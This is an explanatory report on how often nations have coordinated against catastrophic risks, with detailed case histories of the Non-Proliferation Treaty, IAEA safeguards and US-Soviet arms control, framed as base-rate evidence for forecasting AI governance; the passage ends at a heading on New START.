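# How often has the world coordinated on catastrophic risks, and what does the record imply for AI?

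## What counts as success, and what a base rate is

International coordination on catastrophic risks means governments acting together, usually through a treaty or a joint campaign, against dangers that could kill or ruin a large share of humanity. Over the past century, governments have tried this against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the thinning of the ozone layer, climate change and epidemic disease. Some governments and researchers now want to treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) the same way, so we need to forecast whether the states that matter will agree on limits and whether the limits will work.

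A forecaster could start with the details of AI diplomacy, such as who leads in the technology and how the last round of talks went, or could first ask how often comparable efforts have worked. The answer to that question depends on what "comparable" and "worked" mean, and people who disagree about the record often disagree about those definitions.

### The outside view

Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) quotes an example from *Superforecasting*, a book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, in which someone has to guess whether the Renzetti family owns a pet. The best forecasters first look up what share of American households own a pet, about 62%, and then adjust that figure up or down for what they know about the family. The 62% is a base rate, the share of cases of a given kind that had a given outcome. American households are the reference class, the set of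 cases from which the base rate comes. Starting with the base rate is called taking the "outside view". It is tempting to start instead with the "inside view", which means reasoning from the particulars of the case, such as the Renzettis' house or the ages of their children.

The two terms come from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and became famous through the story of a failed textbook. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes how Kahneman worked in 1976 with a team writing a course on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, the members each wrote down how long they thought a complete draft would take, and their estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the others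 had taken seven to ten years to finish. The expert also rated this team slightly below average. Nobody quit, and the work took about eight more years.

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman writes that the close match between forecast and outcome was a fluke and is no evidence for the method. He argues that a well-chosen reference class gives a forecaster a rough idea of the answer. It supplies a "baseline prediction", the one to make when the category is all that one knows, which the forecaster then adjusts for the details of the case. The team was a little below average, so its predicted chance of failure should have been a little above the baseline of 40%.

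Better evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence. Its trained forecasters recorded which parts of their training they had used for each prediction. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, using comparison classes (another name for reference classes) was correlated with greater accuracy, while using some other techniques, including post-mortem analysis, was correlated with lower accuracy. This doesn't show that comparison classes improved the predictions, because forecasters may have used them on questions where a good one was easy to find.

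How far to move from the base rate is disputed. Econlib's claim that most people would forecast better if they ignored the news and used base rates alone is probably too strong for this subject. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation, but not changes of national borders. So knowledge of the case can improve forecasts for at least one of the risks that matter here.

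A more awkward objection is known as "reference-class tennis". Each side of an argument picks the class that suits it, so the numbers don't change the outcome. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff shows that the starting probability that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070 can range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which reference classes one uses and how one combines them. Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but not fatal, because some classes are more plausible than others and the exercise at least reveals which class a person must rely on to reach a high or a low figure. That defence works best when the forecaster chooses the class and defines success before looking at the results.

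### Five tests of success

A base rate should count attempts, each a single international effort with a stated goal, such as a treaty negotiation or a campaign to eradicate a disease. Counting treaties instead would leave out every negotiation that collapsed before anyone signed, making diplomacy look more successful than it has been. It is not always obvious where one attempt ends and the next begins, so any percentage based on the count will be imprecise.

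An attempt can succeed in five senses:

1. Governments signed an agreement or, in the case of a campaign, formally adopted its goal.
2. The agreement is in force for the key states, meaning those without which it cannot do its job.
3. Those states largely comply.
4. The harm is lower than it would otherwise have been.
5. The agreement still stands.

Signature is the easiest of these to check but the least informative, because a state that signs a treaty is usually announcing an intention, and most major treaties bind a state only once it has ratified them. The key states depend on the risk. A treaty on a pollutant could be in force in a hundred countries but not in the three that emit most of it.

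The fourth test is the hardest because it compares what happened with what would have happened without the agreement. Suppose sixty governments sign a convention on an industrial solvent that is poisoning the world's fisheries. Emissions stand at 100,000 tonnes a year, and the parties promise to cut them to 80,000 within ten years. Every party ratifies, and emissions reach 80,000 tonnes on schedule. The convention passes the first three tests. But suppose a cheaper substitute had come on the market a year before the signing, and factories would have switched to it and cut emissions just as much without the convention. The convention then made no difference, so it fails the fourth test.

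If demand for the solvent were booming instead, emissions would double to 200,000 tonnes a year without the convention and rise to 130,000 with it. The convention would pass the fourth test despite the 30% rise, because emissions would be 70,000 tonnes a year lower than without it. Nobody can observe the 200,000 tonnes, so a verdict on this test always relies on an estimate.

The economist Scott Barrett uses a stricter standard. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), he counts an effort as a success if it supplies the intended benefit and leaves the world better off after costs. This is simple to apply when the benefit is all or nothing, as with eradicating a disease. When the benefit comes in degrees, as with cutting pollution, Barrett's benchmark is the amount that yields the greatest net gain for the world as a whole. The fourth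 test counts any real reduction in harm as a success, even if it is small or costs too much, so some attempts that pass would fail a stricter test.

Compliance, the third test, can mislead in the other direction. Barrett (1998) argues that the main constraint on international cooperation is deterring states from free riding, not enforcing compliance among members. If so, a perfect compliance record may mean only that the parties promised what they were going to do anyway, or that reluctant states didn't join. Compliance is much stronger evidence of success when the key states have joined and made demanding commitments.

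### Why states do too little

Safety from a global danger is what economists call a public good. One country's benefit from it leaves no less for the others, and no country can be shut out of it. A stable climate and a low risk of world war are both examples. Countries are therefore tempted to free ride, which means benefiting from others' restraint or effort without contributing. Within a country, the government counters free riding by law, taxing people to pay for the army and fining factories that pollute. There is no world government to do the same to states. States join treaties only by choice, so a treaty has to give each member its own reasons to join and stay.

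Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, apply the argument to AI. A developer that spends money on safety pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit, while a country or company that spends nothing still benefits from others' caution. They say the argument could fail because a few great powers may have enough at stake, and enough resources, to provide some safety whatever others do, for instance by enforcing standards that suit their own interests. But they also warn that great powers acting separately may speed up the race between them.

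The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods uses the Great Lakes, which the United States and Canada share, as its example. Each country can cut its pollution or carry on. In the table, which uses invented numbers, a cut costs the country that makes it 3 and benefits each country by 2. The net result for the United States is listed first and Canada's second.

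| | Canada cuts | Canada pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| United States cuts | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| United States pollutes | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The United States does better by polluting, whatever Canada does. It gets 2 instead of 1 if Canada cuts, and 0 instead of −1 if Canada pollutes. Canada faces the same payoffs, so both pollute and get 0, even though each would get 1 if both cut.

Two countries can escape by a treaty in which each promises to cut only as long as the other does. This threat is believable because a country whose partner cheats does better by stopping its own cuts (0) than by going on alone (−1). Barrett argues that this remedy weakens as the number of countries grows. If a third country joins on the same terms and cheats, the two that keep cutting still receive 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 each, but they fall to 0 if they punish the cheat by stopping their own cuts. The punishment now hurts those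 who impose it, so the cheat can guess that they will not go through with it. A treaty among many states needs some other penalty, one that is severe enough to deter cheating but does not harm the states imposing it so much that they won't use it.

Some shared dangers make cooperation easier. Suppose everyone knows the threshold at which disaster begins, and knows that the world can stay below it only if several large states act. Each of those states then gains by acting if it is confident that the others will. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and people in experiments often cooperate in it, especially when they can talk and watch one another. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* reports, drawing on work by Barrett and Dannenberg, that uncertainty about where the threshold lies turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

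### Four kinds of global public good

How much harm free riding does depends on whose effort the result requires. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett sorts global public goods on that basis, and four of the kinds matter for catastrophic risks.

A single best effort is the easiest to supply, because one capable country can do it for everybody. Anomaly (2009), in a review of the book, gives the example of a missile system that could divert an asteroid. Historically, a private American charity paid for the research behind polio vaccines, which the whole world uses. The effort is worthwhile for one country alone if its own benefit exceeds the full cost. If no single country's benefit does, but the combined benefits of several do, those countries must pool their money, as European states did for the physics laboratory CERN. Anomaly notes that governments may still hold back in the hope that another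 will pay.

The supply of a weakest-link good depends on the country that does least. A disease that still circulates in one country is not eradicated, and a pathogen that becomes drug-resistant in one country can spread to all the others. Such goods are hard to supply because every country must contribute, including those at war or without a working health service. But when every other country has eliminated a disease, the last one often has a strong reason to follow, since it can then stop vaccinating. Rich countries that also want to save money on vaccination have a reason to pay for elimination in poor ones.

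Combined effort describes goods for which only the total contribution matters, whoever makes it. Cuts in greenhouse gases and in ozone-depleting chemicals are examples. Not every country has to take part, and a climate treaty could work without Monaco, but it is hard to get enough cuts in total. A country acting alone reduces its emissions until cutting another tonne would cost more than the benefit to itself. The best outcome for the world requires it to continue until cutting another tonne would cost more than the benefit to all countries together. If a hundred countries are equally affected, the benefit to all of them is a hundred times the benefit to one. Trade can make the problem worse, because polluting industries may expand in countries that have made no cuts.

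The last kind is mutual restraint, which Barrett describes as agreement on what states ought not to do. Promises not to build or test a weapon are examples. Restraint can be cheap, since it may require no new vaccine or power station. It is hard to sustain when a state can gain an advantage by cheating in secret, so it relies heavily on verification, the means by which parties check on one another.

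Anomaly objects that Barrett stretches the scheme to cover matters such as bans on cloning, where people disagree about whether the outcome is good at all. The same caution applies to any danger whose size is disputed, because a government that does not believe in the danger sees no benefit in preventing it.

### Which efforts belong in the record

The reference class for AI here is the main international efforts against risks that could harm a large share of humanity. Barrett names climate change, nuclear proliferation and pandemics as such threats. The class also includes the limits that rival powers have placed on their own nuclear arsenals, the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and the protection of the ozone layer. Together, these cases cover all four kinds of public good. The weapons treaties depend mostly on mutual restraint, while protecting the ozone layer and the climate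 depends mostly on combined effort. Work against disease depends mostly on weakest links and, for new vaccines, on single best efforts.

Chemical weapons are a borderline case, since they could hardly kill as many people as a nuclear war or a severe pandemic. This report includes them because governments long dealt with them together with biological weapons, then implemented the two bans in very different ways. It excludes peacekeeping, trade disputes and the euro zone's budget rules, all of which Barrett also analyses, because failure in these areas can do serious harm but does not by itself put a large part of humanity at risk.

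## Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons

The effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons is a useful first case because one of its leaders made forecasts of what would happen if it failed. Each forecast is an estimate of the counterfactual, which the fourth test requires.

### What people expected and what happened

In March 1963 a reporter asked US President Kennedy whether there was still any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy replied that unless the talks succeeded, there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons.

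The first 4 countries with nuclear weapons were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. China tested a bomb in 1964. By 1975 Israel probably had weapons too, though it has never confirmed this, and India had exploded a nuclear device, bringing the total to at most 7. Pakistan and North Korea have since brought it to 9, counting Russia in place of the Soviet Union.

Kennedy's forecast is a poor guide to what would have happened without diplomacy, so the gap between 20 and 7 is weak evidence of diplomacy's success. He was arguing for a policy and had a reason to stress the danger. He had also been wrong in a debate in October 1960, when he said that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, 2003). Only 5 had weapons by then, and the treaty that now gets most of the credit was still four years away. Part of the error may lie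 in the word "capacity", since many countries that could have built a bomb chose not to.

The number of states that considered nuclear weapons gives a better idea of the demand. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divide the path to a bomb into exploring the option, pursuing a weapon in earnest and acquiring one. They list a little over 20 states that at least explored the option. A later list by the political scientist Philipp Bleek has about 30. On either list, fewer than 20 pursued weapons. Ten have built them.

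| How far they went | Main cases |
|---|---|
| Have weapons today | United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea |
| Built weapons, then dismantled them | South Africa |
| Inherited Soviet weapons, then gave them up | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine |
| Pursued weapons but built none | Argentina, Brazil, Iran (which denies it), Iraq, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan |
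| Explored the option, then dropped it | Australia, Egypt, Sweden, Switzerland and others |

The lists differ most at the first stage, because it is hard to say when a study by a few officials becomes a government's serious interest. Dates are uncertain too. India exploded a device in 1974 but probably had no usable weapon until the late 1980s, so its year of acquisition depends on the definition. Governments also hide their programmes. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a review published by a Washington think tank, points out that so few states have acquired weapons that recoding a handful of events can change a study's result. But on any of the lists, most of the states that looked into weapons never built any, and researchers disagree about why.

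### The bargain of 1968

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It now has 191 parties, according to the UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep theirs but promised in Article VI to pursue disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours were not building bombs either.

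The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a form of mutual restraint on unequal terms, because it allows some members to keep nuclear weapons and forbids the rest to acquire them. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out much of the text together during the Cold War, because neither wanted more nuclear powers, even among its own allies. France and China stayed out until 1992, even though the treaty allowed them to keep their weapons. Any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

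### How safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, monitors compliance. Its checks, known as safeguards, track uranium and plutonium because getting the material is the hardest part of building a bomb. Natural uranium will not explode, so a state must either enrich it, raising the share of the isotope uranium-235, or make plutonium in a reactor and extract it from the used fuel. Both technologies are dual-use. For example, the same centrifuges can enrich uranium a little for a power station or a lot for a weapon.

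The standard procedure for a member without nuclear weapons runs as follows:

1. The state declares all its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the designs of the plants that handle it.
2. Plant operators keep accounts of what arrives, what leaves and what remains.
3. Inspectors visit, count and weigh items, take samples and compare the results with the accounts. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show tampering.
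4. If the figures do not match, the IAEA asks the state to explain.
5. If the explanation fails, the IAEA's 35-member board can find the state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the IAEA's own powers end there. Only the Security Council can impose UN sanctions or authorise force, and any of its five permanent members can veto either step. The same five countries are the treaty's nuclear-weapon states.

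The accounting is simple arithmetic. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. It should then hold 550 kg. If inspectors measure 549 kg, 1 kg is missing on paper. A gap that small is probably a measurement error, and it is well below the 8 kg or so that the IAEA assumes a state could turn into a first bomb. But at a plant this size, a measurement error of 1.5% comes to more than 8 kg. Accounting alone can't rule out theft or diversion there, so inspectors also need the cameras and seals.

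Iraq exposed a worse weakness. It had joined the NPT and the IAEA had inspected it regularly, yet after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at a site that inspectors used to visit. Their earlier checks had covered the material that Iraq declared, all of which was accounted for.

The IAEA's remedy was the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must also report on its uranium mines, nuclear research, manufacture of parts such as centrifuge components, and trade in specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit places beyond the declared plants, usually on 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect dust that may contain traces of enriched uranium. They now look for signs of undeclared work as well as confirming that declared material is still in place. However, the protocol is a separate agreement,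 and a state can decline it without leaving the treaty.

### Did the treaty hold the number down?

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* observes that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards. Supporters of the treaty credit inspections, which they say reduce uncertainty about what other states are doing and make cheating riskier. But the same record could also have come about because the states that joined never wanted weapons, or because something else stopped them.

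Several factors other than the treaty may explain why some countries did not build nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan lived under American nuclear protection. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for their defence, to end their programmes. Sweden concluded that a bomb would cost a great deal and add little to its security. Other countries joined the treaty only after they had decided to give up their weapons or programmes. South Africa dismantled its weapons before joining in 1991. Argentina and Brazil gave up their programmes as civilian governments replaced military ones, and joined later in the 1990s.

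Still, the effects of the treaty and outside pressure are hard to separate. After India's 1974 test, the United States and Canada threatened to withhold nuclear technology and materials from states that had not ratified the treaty. The treaty gave suppliers a clear condition to set, and its inspections let them check whether customers complied. Without it, suppliers could have made similar demands, but each would have had to negotiate and police its own terms.

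Statistical studies try to measure the NPT's effect by comparing members with non-members. CSIS reports that of 13 such studies, 6 found less proliferation among members and 7 found mixed results or no significant relationship. The most careful study, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016), used a range of national characteristics to estimate how likely each country was to have ratified the NPT by a given year. It then paired country-years (one country in one year) that were similar on these measures but differed in membership. Suppose two countries each had an estimated 70% chance of having ratified by 1975, but only one had done so. If the non-member was more likely to seek weapons, and the same was true across many such pairs, membership is a plausible reason.

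Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated that a country outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, nearly six times the 1.14% chance for a member.

The treaty's effect is hard to measure because governments choose whether to join. CSIS describes three types of member. The first never wanted nuclear weapons and gives up nothing by signing. The second wanted them but joins under pressure or to get nuclear technology, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then keep it from building them. The third joins under one government, and a later government that wants weapons finds leaving too conspicuous. The treaty restrains only the second and third types, but they look the same as the first in the data, partly because a state that secretly wants weapons will pretend that it doesn't.

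Matching helps only as far as the measured characteristics reflect what governments want. If the countries that joined were less interested in weapons in ways that nobody measured, the sixfold difference overstates the treaty's effect. According to CSIS, Fuhrmann and Lupu tested for this and found that the unmeasured differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. Smaller differences could still shrink it. Comparing members with non-members could also understate the treaty's benefit, because when the treaty keeps one country from arming, its neighbours are safer whether or not they have joined.

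The history of ratification gives some reason to think that some states believed they were giving something up when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) uses Australia and Switzerland to illustrate how states decided to ratify. Both had looked into acquiring nuclear weapons, and both took years to ratify the treaty after signing it.

The treaty probably reduced the number of nuclear states, though by less than a sixfold difference in risk would suggest. We don't know how much of the credit belongs to American alliances and pressure, and we can't determine it from the statistics.

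### The states outside

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they didn't break it by building nuclear weapons. Each faced at least one dangerous rival and judged that the benefits of the bomb outweighed the drawbacks. They illustrate Barrett's warning that a treaty can have perfect compliance because reluctant states stayed out.

India also showed how civilian nuclear aid could lead to a weapon. The plutonium for its 1974 explosion came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Pakistan then sped up its own programme, partly by using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from a European company. Both countries tested weapons in 1998. Khan's network later sold the centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. A few countries outside a treaty can therefore weaken it even for its members, by provoking their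 neighbours and by selling weapons technology.

### North Korea

North Korea is the only state to have withdrawn from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It joined in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992, and they soon found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. Safeguards worked at this stage, but a decade of bargaining over the penalty followed. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended it, and in 1994 agreed to freeze its reactors in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

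The claim that no state has built a bomb under safeguards is accurate, but it makes safeguards sound more effective than they have been. North Korea acquired much of its expertise and its first plutonium while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then left before testing a weapon. Other governments had years of warning but could not agree on a penalty that would work and whose consequences they could tolerate. China feared that North Korea would collapse, and a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery fire.

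### Iran

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970. Wasil and colleagues write that it secretly expanded its nuclear work in the late 1990s and early 2000s under a programme called the Amad Plan. An Iranian opposition group, rather than the IAEA, exposed the effort in 2002. Inspectors then found that Iran had violated its obligations, and the IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions.

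In 2015, after years of negotiation, Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections, and the others lifted economic sanctions. The United States left in 2018, arguing that the deal restricted the programme too little and did not cover Iran's missiles or its part in regional conflicts. Iran kept to the limits at first, as IAEA reports confirmed, but reduced its compliance as American sanctions tightened. By 2021 it was enriching some uranium to 60%, not far from the roughly 90% usually used in weapons.

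If the 2015 Iran nuclear deal is counted as a separate attempt, it passed the first three tests for about two years and then failed the fifth. The United States was the first to leave, although the deal was meant to restrain Iran.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign. They began a second war on 28 February 2026, and attacks again hit nuclear facilities. Under an interim agreement in June, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without ending them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The agreement left the future of the nuclear programme to two more months of talks. The head of the IAEA expected inspectors to return, but Tehran said they could come only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will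 visit Iran sites* (2026).

IAEA inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites in November. The agency had already told its members in June that it had no information on Iran's stock of enriched uranium, in a confidential document described in AP's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). It is now also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it has never seen. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the bombing began the next day, when the IAEA had planned to inspect it. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

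The episode is an extreme case of the transparency–security trade-off, in which inspections that prove compliance may also reveal secrets a rival can exploit. A government that expects to be bombed has a reason to keep the locations of its plants secret, whether or not the declaration influenced the timing of this attack.

Some Iranian politicians want to leave the NPT. Lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill in September, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). On 23 November the Russian parliamentary newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026) reported that the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee had said parliament would quickly pass such a law once the country's leaders decided to leave. The leaders had not made that decision, and Salem (2026), in *US and Iran are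 quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, described continuing talks with Washington.

### The 2026 Review Conference

Members meet every five years or so to review the treaty and try to agree on a joint statement. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without one. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) traces the failure largely to a sentence declaring that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and never put the text forward.

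The draft had already lost much of its content. The five recognised nuclear powers, which agreed on little else, had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. A paragraph on North Korea's weapons was also cut, apparently because Russia objected.

*The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) points out that this was the third conference in a row to fail, which had never happened before. Viet called the result "disastrous for this regime". That may be too gloomy, since conferences in 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without agreement, and the treaty's obligations do not depend on a joint statement. The failures are stronger evidence about whether members could agree to strengthen the treaty, or to respond together if another state left. On that question, *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) concludes that stated support remains strong but follow-through has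 been weak.

### The verdict on the five tests

The NPT easily passes the first test, signature, but only partly passes the second, being in force for the key states. These are the states able to supply the technology and those with a strong motive to build a bomb. All five recognised nuclear powers now belong, as do Germany, Japan, South Korea and other countries that could probably build weapons within a few years. But India, Israel and Pakistan do not belong, and North Korea left.

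States have mostly kept their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The IAEA's board has found Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran in breach of their safeguards obligations. These six are about 3% of the treaty's members without recognised nuclear weapons. That figure overstates the treaty's success, because most of those members probably never wanted a bomb, and cheating was common among the few that did. It is much more doubtful whether the nuclear powers have kept their side of the bargain, which depends on the separate history of limits on their arsenals.

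Nonproliferation probably passes the fourth test. Even a modest effect on the number of nuclear states would matter, since each new one adds rivalries in which a war could turn nuclear and places where an accident could happen. A minority of scholars, most famously Kenneth Waltz, have argued that more nuclear states would make wars rarer by making them too dangerous to start, but few governments have been willing to accept nuclear weapons in neighbouring states on that basis.

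The treaty also passes the fifth test, for now. It has been in force for 56 years and has lost one member, North Korea. An Iranian withdrawal would threaten the treaty more than North Korea's did, because Saudi Arabia has said it would get a bomb if Iran did.

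## Limiting the nuclear arsenals of rival powers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty left the nuclear powers to limit their own weapons through separate agreements. Most of these were between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), which led the arms race and saw each other as their main enemy. Excluding minor agreements, there were a dozen attempts between 1946 and 2010, the first before the Soviet Union had a bomb.

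### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage everything that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and would license and inspect less dangerous work. No country could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator from punishment. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, had about nine. Under the plan, it would stop making them and dispose of its stock only once the system of control was working.

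Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stockpiles within three months, then work out controls. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto and objected to inspection as interference in its internal affairs. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was useless without Soviet consent.

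The order of the steps mattered because each side's plan required the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no way to check that the Soviet Union was not building any.

A better sequence might not have saved the plan. Stalin already had a secret bomb project, which led to a test in August 1949, and he probably would not have stopped it for any offer the United States could have made. Historians also disagree about how sincere the American offer was. Baruch's insistence on ending the veto gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse, and the US Navy exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks.

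### The 1963 test ban and the 1964 freeze

The first success came in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. They agreed not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space or under water. They had wanted to ban underground tests too, but these were hard to tell from earthquakes without visiting the site. The United States asked for at least seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. The treaty therefore covered only tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory, for example by sampling the air for radioactive dust.

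The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, although France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. It did little to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and conducted more tests after 1963 than before.

In January 1964 US President Johnson proposed freezing the number and characteristics of long-range bombers and missiles, and of the systems for defending against them. The plan would have required inspectors at weapons factories. The Soviet Union dismissed the inspections as espionage. It also had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, so a freeze would have made its inferiority permanent. The proposal failed, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up.

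### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969 and produced two agreements, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. One was a five-year interim agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles (silos on land and tubes on submarines). It let the Soviet Union keep more silos than the United States, about 1,600 to 1,054, partly because the United States had more bombers and better missiles.

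The other was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. Limits on defence reduce the pressure to build more offensive weapons. Suppose a country wants to be sure that, after being attacked, it could still get 200 warheads past its rival's defences. It needs 300 surviving warheads if the rival has 100 perfect interceptors, and 1,200 if the rival has 1,000. The treaty allowed each side two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 amendment cut this to one site.

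Both agreements relied on "national technical means", satellites and other sensors that a country operates from outside its rival's territory. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's. Satellites could show how many silos a country had, but could not show how many warheads each missile carried. Both countries were learning to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. The freeze treated a hundred silos the same whether they held 100 warheads or 1,000. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, calls the failure to limit multiple warheads one of the most glaring lapses in the history of arms control.

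The interim agreement ran out in 1977. Its successor, SALT II, set equal limits on launchers and restricted missiles with multiple warheads. President Carter and Brezhnev signed it in 1979, but Carter asked the Senate to put it aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Both countries largely observed it anyway until 1986, when President Reagan said the United States would no longer do so.

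The ABM Treaty lasted longer. The Soviet Union broke it by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. It admitted the violation in 1989 and took the radar down. The United States withdrew from the treaty in June 2002, after giving the required six months' notice, so that it could build a national missile defence.

### INF and START

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. These Soviet missiles could hit West European capitals within minutes, and American ones in Europe could reach the Soviet Union almost as fast, so commanders would have had very little time to decide whether a warning was real. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991.

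Wolfsthal notes that the INF Treaty was the first of these agreements to allow on-site inspections. Each side watched the other destroy missiles and stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

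The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in July 1991, was the first to require deep cuts in long-range weapons. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. START closed the gap in SALT by counting a set number of warheads for each type of missile, including ten for the largest Soviet one. It also allowed a dozen kinds of inspection. The Soviet Union collapsed five months after the signing, and START took effect only in December 1994, once Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had agreed to give up the Soviet weapons on their territory. It expired on schedule in December 2009.

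START II, signed in 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. It never entered into force, and Russia abandoned it the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

### The 1996 test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would extend the 1963 ban to underground tests. It can enter into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of them have not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed.

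The treaty has still had some effect. Its network of sensors for shock waves and airborne radioactive particles is mostly complete and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, the only ones any country has announced since 1998. The United States has kept to the ban even though its Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. It is uncertain whether every other country has. American officials allege that China has resumed testing, and the two governments have met quietly about it this year, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

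### New START

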